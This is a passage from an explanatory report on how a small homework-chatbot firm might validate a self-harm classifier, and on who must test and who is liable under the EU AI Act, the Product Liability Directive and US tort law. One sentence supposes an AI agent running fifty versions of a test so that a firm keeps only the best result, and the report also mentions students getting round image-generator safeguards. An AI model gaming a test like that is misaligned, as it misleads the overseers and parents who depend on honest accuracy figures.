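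A language model can also do some of the labelling. It applies a written policy consistently, and on borderline messages it may well do better than five programmers. But the firm can find out whether it does only by comparing the model's labels with a clinician's. Faulkner and colleagues' warning against using models to estimate a classifier's overall accuracy applies here too.

Some automated tools are designed to find failures rather than measure a miss rate. *STELLAR* (2026) searches for as many inputs as possible that make an application fail, within a fixed number of tests. Its evaluation included a navigation assistant from BMW. This approach is very useful to a developer who wants to fix the failures. But because the tool targets inputs likely to cause failures, if 40% of the tests fail, that doesn't mean the product fails for 40% of its users. *STELLAR* also uses a language model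 to decide which tests have failed, and examines how accurate such judges are.

A firm that understands little about testing can also misread a tool's results. In one study reviewed by Deng and colleagues, many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their models with the ones they had picked. An AI agent could help an honest firm by explaining the measurements. But a firm that wanted a good result could just as easily have the agent run fifty versions of a test and keep only the best one.

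The firm would still have to get permission to use students' messages, decide what counts as a worrying one and choose how many misses it would accept. It would also need somebody qualified to label some of the messages. If AI selected 300 difficult messages and two clinicians each spent a minute on every one, the labelling would take ten hours in total, which a five-person firm could probably afford. The firm would then have good examples of where its classifier fails, but it couldn't promise parents that the classifier misses fewer than one student in a hundred.

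## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The EU's AI Act is the European law most likely to require a small firm to find out where its classifier fails. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It also binds companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use the output, so an Ohio company that offers homework help to students in Spain would have to follow it.

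The Act requires testing before release only for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that excludes many ordinary chatbots. The requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Who the law calls a provider

Article 3 of the Act defines both parties, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, includes the definitions. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

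The homework firm sells its chatbot under its own name, so it is the chatbot's legal provider. In IBM's and Meta's documents, the same firm is a deployer because it installs their classifiers. A model card's instruction that deployers test and the AI Act's requirement that providers test can therefore both apply to the same five-person firm. The legal deployer is the school that gives the chatbot to its students. If families use the chatbot at home, the firm is arguably both legal provider and legal deployer, since it runs the system itself.

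It is less clear whether the company that made the classifier is a provider under the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Microsoft's hosted moderation service probably meets this definition. A downloadable classifier may be only a model, and the Act regulates models in their own right only if they are general-purpose. A company that releases a narrow classifier for download may therefore not be a legal provider.

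| Party | In classifier documents | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, for Granite Guardian | Provider | Provider if the classifier counts as an AI system or a general-purpose model; otherwise at most a supplier |
| Microsoft, for its hosted classifier | Provider | Probably the provider of an AI system that isn't high-risk |
| Homework firm | Deployer | Provider of the chatbot, and perhaps its deployer |
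| School that gives students the chatbot | Customer | Deployer |
| Student using it at home | User | Neither |

### When the chatbot is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide for education technology companies, summarises those in education: deciding who gets admitted, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits someone, and detecting cheating in tests. A chatbot that explains algebra on request is probably not on this list, but it probably would be if the firm added a feature that marked essays for schools and decided what each student should study next.

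The firm could still argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It would have to write down its reasons before launch and register the system. It couldn't use this exemption if the chatbot profiled students (Article 6(3) and (4)).

Under Article 6(1), a "safety component" can also be high-risk, but only if it is part of a product that falls under certain EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, and that needs a third-party assessment before sale. Since the 2026 amendment, safety components include any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which almost exactly describes a classifier that looks for suicidal messages. Such a classifier could be high-risk in a talking doll, but not on a homework website under this rule, because those product laws don't cover the website.

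Article 5(1)(f) also bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions. The ban may not cover written messages, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. If it does cover them, its exception for medical or safety reasons should allow a classifier that looks for suicidal intent, but not a feature that reports which students seem bored.

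If the chatbot is high-risk, the homework firm, as its legal provider, must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. The most important duty for validation is to test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose (Article 9(8)). The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and must take account of the setting in which they will use it (Article 10).

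These rules come close to requiring local validation. The firm would have to decide in advance how many misses would stop the launch, such as the limit of ten in 50 messages suggested earlier. It could hardly rely on test messages written by adults. And because the duty applies to the whole system, a good score on IBM's model card would not be enough. But the Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate. A firm that chose 30% would comply if it could persuade a regulator that this was acceptable for teenagers at risk of suicide, which seems unlikely but possible.

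The chatbot must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the firm must state in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15). Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists what the firm must do before launch: complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the system. The firm does the assessment of an educational system itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can require an outside body. No independent tester would have to review the firm's results before students started using the chatbot.

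### What suppliers owe the firm

The homework firm can't describe the limits of a classifier it knows little about. Article 25(4), reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, is meant to solve this problem. It requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the legal provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplied items and made breaches punishable by fines.

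If the firm used Microsoft's or Amazon's hosted classifier in a high-risk chatbot, it and the vendor would need such an agreement. The firm could ask for miss rates on self-harm in each language, but a company with five employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms, which would help more if they included a table of error rates.

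IBM might have no obligations to the firm under this article, which exempts suppliers that release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. IBM releases Granite Guardian under such a licence, Apache 2.0. But the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so it applies only if Granite Guardian isn't classified as one.

A different rule applies when somebody turns an existing product into a high-risk one. Under Article 25(1), a legal deployer, distributor or other company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

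- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A school that used an ordinary homework chatbot to grade exams would probably fall under the third rule and take over all the duties of a legal provider, including testing. The chatbot's maker would then have to give the school technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access "including for testing and validation". The EU added these requirements to Article 25(2) in 2026. Supporters of a divided duty want something similar from every provider of a classifier.

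However, the firm has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service is enough. The firm would then have followed the law, and the school would still be responsible for a system it couldn't examine properly.

### When the classifier is a general-purpose model

Many safety classifiers are language models, so a classifier might count as a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough test, which a model passes if its training used more than 10^23 floating point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But PYMNTS, a financial news site, reports that a model trained for a specific task, such as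 transcribing speech, doesn't count even if its training used enough computing power.

Llama Guard 4 answers with "safe" or "unsafe" and a few codes, so it is probably too narrow. gpt-oss-safeguard is a less clear case because it can also chat and answer general-knowledge questions.

A company that makes a classifier by training somebody else's general-purpose model further could also become the legal provider of a new model. This almost never happens, because the extra training would have to use more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A common estimate of training computation is:

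computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) would take about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. Training it on another 100 million tokens of harmful and harmless messages would take about 4.8 × 10^18 operations, or 1/120,000 as many. The company would need to use 4 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

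If the company can't find out how much computation the original used, it applies a fixed figure. For the most capable models, this is a third of 10^25 operations (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). That is nearly 700,000 times the computation used for the extra training in the example.

A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* defended the high threshold by saying that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". This reasoning is sensible for a bakery adapting a chatbot, but it works less well for safety classifiers, because the amount of computation used to modify a classifier is a poor guide to how much its errors change. A few hours of training on badly labelled messages could double a classifier's miss rate while using far less computation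 than the threshold.

If a classifier counts as a general-purpose model, Article 53(1)(b) requires its legal provider to give companies that build it into their systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the maximum length of inputs, and the data used for training and testing. The list does not include error rates. Under Article 53(1)(a), the legal provider must document the results of its evaluations, but only has to show them to regulators who ask. A homework firm could therefore receive everything in Annex XII and still not know how many suicidal students the classifier misses.

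Open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose systemic risk. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data in return for access, unless the data is collected only for security. OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard for free under Apache 2.0, so Article 53 probably doesn't require it to give the homework firm any documents.

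Together with Article 25(4), this means that if gpt-oss-safeguard is a general-purpose model and the firm builds it into a high-risk chatbot, the firm and OpenAI need a written agreement, even though the firm only downloaded the model and has had no contact with OpenAI. If the model isn't general-purpose, they don't need an agreement, although the firm needs the same information.

### Safeguards on the most capable models

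The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the legal provider has to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, find and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

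Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand attempts to get around them. A company that runs a classifier on its own frontier model would have to check that the classifier withstands such attempts. Meta refused to sign the code, but refusing doesn't remove the duties in Article 55.

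This is a real duty to validate a classifier, and it falls on a company with the money and staff to do it. But it covers only the four systemic risks named in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A filter could stop every question about nerve agents and miss most messages about self-harm, and the company might still meet this part of the law. The homework firm also gets no right to see the results.

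### When none of these rules applies

An ordinary homework chatbot that answers questions but does not grade work probably falls outside all of these groups. The firm still has to make sure students know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and mark generated content as artificial (Article 50). It has to help its employees learn about AI (Article 4), though since July 2026 it no longer has to ensure that they know enough. It must also avoid banned practices, such as exploiting children's vulnerabilities in a way that is likely to cause significant harm.

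The firm could do all this with an untested classifier, or with none. The AI Act doesn't require operators of an ordinary chatbot for teenagers to know whether it detects that a student is suicidal. Other EU laws on data protection, consumer rights and product safety still apply, and a family could seek compensation under separate rules.

This follows from how the Act assigns risk, which depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. The chatbot is intended to help with homework. It is foreseeable that students will sometimes confide in it, but Article 9 would require a legal provider to consider this only if something else had already made the chatbot high-risk.

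### What a school has to do

A school that uses a high-risk chatbot has duties of its own as the legal deployer. The main ones are in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign competent and trained people to oversee the system, with the authority to do so;
- make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it may pose a risk, stop using it and tell the legal provider or distributor and the authorities;
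- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

None of these duties requires measuring errors before use. The rule on input data would stop a school from feeding French essays to a system built for English ones, but it doesn't require the school to test the system. The duty to stop using a risky system could protect students only if the school finds out about the risk, and messages the classifier misses are harder to notice than false alarms.

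Some legal deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system (Article 27). They include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Eduverse expects educational institutions to fall into the first two groups. The school would have to describe who might be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. This could lead the school to ask who reads the alerts at weekends, but it could complete the assessment without sending the chatbot any test messages.

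### The bans on sexual images

Classifiers matter more directly under two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans apply very differently to legal providers and legal deployers.

A legal provider breaks the bans by releasing a system intended for such material. It also breaks them by releasing a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and correct misuse, if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A legal deployer breaks the bans only by using a system in order to produce the material. The European Union's explanation of the law adds that a legal deployer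 may use a system for lawful purposes even if the provider didn't install the necessary safeguards, and that accidental results don't count as a breach.

If the homework firm added an image generator for school projects, it would also be that system's provider under the Act. A student could foreseeably ask it to undress a classmate in a photograph, so the firm would need safeguards, even though other companies had made the image model and the classifier. A school that offered the tool for art lessons would not break the ban if a student got round the safeguards. A student using the tool privately would not normally count as a deployer, though criminal law might still apply.

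The law's explanatory text lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and "content classification and filtering mechanisms". Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood in the specific case. A firm can hardly demonstrate this without testing, so the ban comes close to a duty to validate. Like the rules on high-risk systems, the ban sets no maximum miss rate. If a classifier missed one attempt in 1,000 and users made 50,000 attempts a month, the system would produce 50 banned images a month. A regulator would have to decide whether that was reliable prevention.

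Testing whether a filter stops child sexual abuse material is legally dangerous because the tester has to try to produce it. The amending law allows evaluation and attempted attacks that check compliance, but only where national law provides a defence. A small firm needs legal advice before trying this, and it has an unusually strong reason to ask the provider or a specialist laboratory for test results.

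### Where the Act requires testing

The rules differ so much that a classifier with the same weights and the same miss rate can fall under any of them.

| Situation | Who has to test before release | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a high-risk use listed in Annex III | Its legal provider, such as the homework firm | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk classifier in a product such as a toy | Usually the product's manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |
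| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's legal provider, for systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |
| System that could foreseeably produce the banned sexual material | Its legal provider, in effect | 2 December 2026 |
| School using a high-risk chatbot | No test, but instructions, oversight and monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Ordinary chatbot | Nobody | – |

The Act mostly makes the company that sells the finished product responsible for testing. The company that made the classifier has no such duty unless it also sells the product or owns a model with systemic risk. Microsoft and OpenAI, which tell customers to test their classifiers, could cite this to support their view. But the Act also partly supports making providers responsible, because it doesn't make the user at the end of the chain do the testing.

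### Later dates and lighter paperwork

The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards for complying with them and many national authorities were not ready. Cooley, a law firm, calls the change "targeted relief" and advises companies to keep preparing.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its legal provider has to comply only after a significant change to the design (Article 111(2)). The homework firm could launch its essay marker in November 2027 and avoid the testing rules as long as it did not significantly change the design. If it intended the system for public authorities, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Few chatbots stay the same for long, so the exception may not last, but it gives firms a reason to launch before testing.

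Small and medium-sized firms can also fill in a shorter form for the technical documentation and meet parts of the quality management requirements in a simplified way. The 2026 law extended some of this relief to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets. By August 2027, each EU country must also open at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision.

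Maximum fines are lower for small firms too. For violations of most rules on high-risk systems, the maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, it is whichever is lower, so if the homework firm had a turnover of €500,000, its maximum fine would be €15,000. For breaking a ban, the limits are €35 million and 7%, which would cap the firm's fine at €35,000.

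None of this relief reduces the amount of testing. Article 17 lets a small firm adapt its quality management to its size, but requires the same rigour and level of protection. That is right in principle, because a student whose message is missed faces the same risk whatever the size of the company.

### Who enforces the rules

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its legal provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

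The Commission's AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose developer made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, along with AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices and order companies to explain their systems. It can impose penalties on companies that don't cooperate, up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay.

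National authorities supervise most other systems, including those of a homework firm that builds on another company's model. Enforcement could be uneven, because an authority in a small country may know much less about classifiers than the AI Office does. Either regulator would normally need to find a breach of the Act before fining anyone, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't breach the Act by missing a message about suicide.

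### Does this division suit small firms?

Supporters can argue that the Act requires little of small firms unless they choose a sensitive use. A company that modifies a model slightly doesn't become responsible for the whole model, and one that sells a high-risk product can fill in simpler forms. Loyens & Loeff, another law firm, describes the postponed deadlines as a way to give companies, "particularly smaller ones", more time. Firms that sell a product also know things about its users that no classifier company could know.

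Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, is less optimistic about small legal deployers. Sharma assessed about a dozen organisations and found that many saw the long list of duties for legal providers and concluded that compliance was "the vendor's job". They often had no list of the AI systems they used, no named person in charge of oversight and no plan for suspending a system that went wrong. Sharma runs a company and writes from experience with its clients, and a dozen cases are too few to show how common this is. But the pattern resembles what Widder and Nafus found among AI engineers.

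The AI Now Institute and its co-signatories warned in 2023 against leaving responsibility with companies that couldn't fulfil it. The Act avoids this for systemic risks but not for a high-risk homework chatbot. The chatbot company's five employees would be responsible for the accuracy of a system whose most important part they had downloaded from a company that might not have to give them any information. Shorter forms would reduce their paperwork, but they would still need a clinician and a few hundred realistic messages from distressed teenagers to test the system.

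A message about suicidal thoughts probably counts as health data, which EU law protects strictly. Article 4a, one of the 2026 amendments, makes such messages a little easier to use. It allows legal providers and deployers to process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain kinds of bias. The homework firm might use it to check whether its classifier misses more messages from Spanish-speaking students than from others, if synthetic or anonymised messages wouldn't be enough. The firm couldn't rely on this article to measure the overall miss rate, or to pass the messages to IBM or to a laboratory shared with other homework companies. For either, it would need another legal basis, most likely the explicit consent of students or their parents.

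## Who pays when a classifier fails

A 15-year-old in Germany tells the homework chatbot that she wants to hurt herself. The classifier gives her message a low score, so nobody at the firm sees it. That evening she injures herself badly enough to need months of treatment. The firm may not have broken any rule in the AI Act, but her family can still sue for compensation.

Under new EU rules, the firm and often the classifier's provider are liable if the family can establish a defect, even if both companies were careful. The provider can't avoid liability just by showing that it told the firm to test the classifier. American law gives the provider more defenses, and contracts between the two companies can change who ultimately pays.

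### Whom the family can sue in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The date was 9 December until the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed it. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A chatbot launched in November 2026 would probably come under the new rules after its first substantial modification, which could be a software update.

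Software is now a product whether people download it or use it over the internet. The recitals (explanatory text) in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat the legal provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, so the homework firm is the chatbot's manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people without proof of fault, but not for money they lose.

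| Party | Liable to the family under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Homework firm | Yes, if the chatbot is defective, including because of a classifier the firm built in |
| Provider of a paid classifier | Yes, if the classifier is defective and made the chatbot defective |
| Provider of a free, open-source classifier | Only if it supplied the classifier as part of a commercial activity |
| School that gave the student the chatbot | Probably not, though national negligence law may apply |

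A classifier can be a component even if it runs on Microsoft's servers, because the definition includes intangible items and connected digital services. If both companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either one (joint and several liability), and the company that pays can then seek a share from the other.

The family can claim for physical injury and for medically recognised damage to psychological health. Compensation covers losses such as treatment costs and lost income, and pain and suffering where national law allows it. The Directive also covers damage to property and personal data, but not purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A student who was upset for a week but had no diagnosable condition would probably have no claim under it.

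### What the family has to prove

The family must prove that the product was defective, that the student suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A homework firm can foresee that some teenagers will confide in its chatbot.

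Courts must also consider any failure by a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a classifier that looks for suicidal messages closely resembles one. The chatbot as a whole is meant to help with homework, so this factor may count more heavily against the classifier's provider than against the firm.

The family may find causation harder to prove than the defect, because the firm could argue that a flag would not have helped. In the study by Glasner and colleagues, clinicians reached only 42% of the people who had triggered an alert. If the firm would have done no better, and the student needed someone to reach her, then a flag would more likely than not have failed to prevent the injury. Many national courts require more certainty than "more likely than not", which would weaken the family's case further.

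The Directive makes the family's task easier in several ways. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant doesn't disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the firm had sold a high-risk chatbot without the testing that the AI Act requires, the family could probably rely on the rule about safety requirements. The Act doesn't require that testing for an ordinary homework chatbot.

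Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of complexity, and families don't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

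Under the disclosure rules, once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and even to compile it into an understandable document. If the firm had launched despite an acceptance test that found 15 misses in 50 messages, it would have to hand over that result. A firm that never tested would have no such record, but it would have little evidence to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

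These disclosure rules apply to defendants, and national law governs disclosure by third parties. The provider may have unpublished error rates for self-harm messages, so the family has a reason to sue the provider as well as the firm.

The firm might also argue that the student was partly responsible for her injury. The Directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. But a court may be reluctant to blame a distressed child for the behaviour the classifier was meant to detect.

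### Whether an instruction to test protects the provider

A provider can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the student. A disclaimer in the Apache 2.0 licence may affect what the firm can recover from IBM, but the student never accepted that licence, and the Directive would override the disclaimer even if she had. A provider also can't make a defective product safe by attaching a warning. According to the recitals, a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

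The firm's failure to test doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the family either. If a defective product and someone else's act or omission both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer is still liable for the full amount.

However, an instruction to test can help the provider argue that its classifier wasn't defective, because courts consider how a manufacturer presented its product. A component maker also has a specific defence if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of the company that made it. How well these arguments work will depend on what went wrong:

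- **The classifier misses plain English statements about self-harm.** If the provider advertised it for finding them, a general instruction to test is unlikely to help much.
- **The student wrote in German, but the provider had warned that it tested only in English.** The provider could argue that the firm chose an unsuitable component.
- **The firm left the chatbot's reply in the text it sent for checking.** If the provider had documented the correct layout, it would have a strong argument that the defect came from the firm's design.

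A specific warning is therefore worth more to a provider in court than a vague one.

A manufacturer can argue that a defect was undiscoverable only if nobody could have found it with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew or could afford. Having only five employees therefore doesn't excuse the firm. If a well-equipped laboratory could have found that the classifier missed hints in German, the defence would fail.

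Updates create another risk for the firm. Manufacturers normally aren't liable for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, but this exemption doesn't cover software that remains under their control. The Directive treats a third party's updates as under the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consented to them. If Amazon updated its classifier overnight and the miss rate doubled, the firm could be liable for the resulting harm before anyone there had noticed the change.

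### When the classifier is free

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university group published a classifier on those terms and the firm built it into a paid chatbot, the family could sue the firm under the Directive but not the university, and the firm would have nobody to share the damages with.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers IBM's Granite Guardian or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Putting software on a public site doesn't by itself make its supply commercial, but free software can still be supplied commercially. IBM and OpenAI could argue that they don't charge money or collect personal data in return for these models. The family could reply that both companies benefit commercially when developers use their models. Meta might have more difficulty with Llama Guard 4 because its licence restricts how people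 may use the model, while the recitals describe open-source licences as letting anyone run and change the software.

Choosing a free classifier could therefore be expensive for the firm. If it paid a commercial vendor for a similar one, the family could sue the vendor too.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

People generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country passes legislation to implement it. The deadline for that legislation is 9 December 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, so the student could use the new rules if the chatbot came out after they took effect.

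A student in Austria might have to wait, because the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey published in late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished implementing the Directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Until a country implements the Directive, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

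Countries aren't supposed to make the rules stricter or weaker except where the Directive allows it, but a family could still find it easier to win in some countries than in others. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for the presumption about excessive difficulties, and that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects.

The EU also considered separate rules for claims based on fault, such as a claim that a school carelessly ignored an alert. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament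 called for new liability rules, while centre-right members argued that Europe needed less regulation. For now, fault-based claims like the one against the school depend on national law.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

If the student lived in Florida instead, her family would rely mostly on state law, which differs across the country. They would probably claim negligence and product liability.

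To win a negligence claim, the family has to show that a defendant owed the student a duty of reasonable care, breached it and caused her injury. The firm built a product for teenagers and could foresee messages about self-harm, so releasing it without testing the classifier may well have been careless. The firm might reply that people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. It might also argue that self-harm was an independent act that broke the chain of causation. Many American courts have traditionally accepted that argument in cases of suicide, with exceptions.

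The classifier itself could help the family answer the argument about rescue. Under a long-standing rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a company that undertakes to protect someone can be liable for doing so carelessly if this increases the danger or if people are harmed because they relied on the protection. If the firm had advertised that it watched for students in distress, parents might have left their children alone with the chatbot for that reason. A firm that never installed a classifier would have made no such promise, so this rule could discourage companies from offering protection.

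In a product liability claim, the family would argue that the chatbot or the classifier was defectively designed. Many states require evidence that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The family might show that a lower threshold would have caught the message with an acceptable number of false alarms. The provider could not rely entirely on its warnings, because courts generally don't treat a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. But courts disagree about when software is a product, so the family might lose before anyone examined the threshold.

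### A provider that supplied only a part

American courts often treat suppliers of components more leniently than makers of finished products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component, and the integration made the finished product defective and caused the harm.

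A classifier that misses obvious statements about self-harm could be defective even if its provider had little to do with the chatbot. If the classifier worked well but the firm set the threshold far too high, the provider would be liable only if it had taken a substantial part in that decision. Publishing a model card and some sample code probably wouldn't count, but sending an engineer to choose the firm's threshold might. A cautious provider could therefore give small deployers less help, even though they need it most.

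A provider that told the firm to test might also use the sophisticated-intermediary defence, which concerns a supplier's duty to warn the people who eventually use or encounter its product. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet this duty by adequately warning its immediate buyer, or by selling to a buyer that knows or should know of the danger. In either case, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass on appropriate warnings.

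That defence failed for a company that supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a major manufacturer of asbestos products. The court upheld the jury's verdict because the evidence didn't establish that the supplier had actually and reasonably relied on Johns-Manville to warn its users.

The defence looks even weaker for a supplier that relied on the homework firm. A provider that advertises to customers with no machine-learning experience, as Microsoft does, would have trouble arguing that it reasonably relied on their expertise. It would have a better case if it had asked customers about their testing or refused to supply those who couldn't do any. The defence covers only a failure to warn, so a provider could succeed with it and still be liable for a defective design.

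### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most relevant American case concerned a chatbot rather than a classifier. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the founders of Character Technologies.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She dismissed the claims against Alphabet and a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She was also not persuaded at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's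 Lawsuit Over Suicide*.

The ruling allowed product liability claims about the app's design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) quotes the judge's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This could help a family suing over a message the classifier missed, because a badly set threshold is part of an app's design.

The judge let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, although Google argued that the complaint didn't identify any Google component in the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind this decision, including that Google originally built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app and "substantially participated in integrating its models". Google told Law360 that it didn't make any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI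 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

A company that only publishes a classifier for download is much further removed from its deployers. The family in the homework firm example could hardly claim that IBM helped integrate Granite Guardian if IBM didn't know the firm existed. They would have to argue that the classifier itself was defective.

The decision also came before any trial, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. No jury considered them. On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Reuters's *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide*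 (2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Neither the decision nor the settlements establish whether Google was legally a component maker, or how much it should have paid compared with Character Technologies.

### Other cases and new laws

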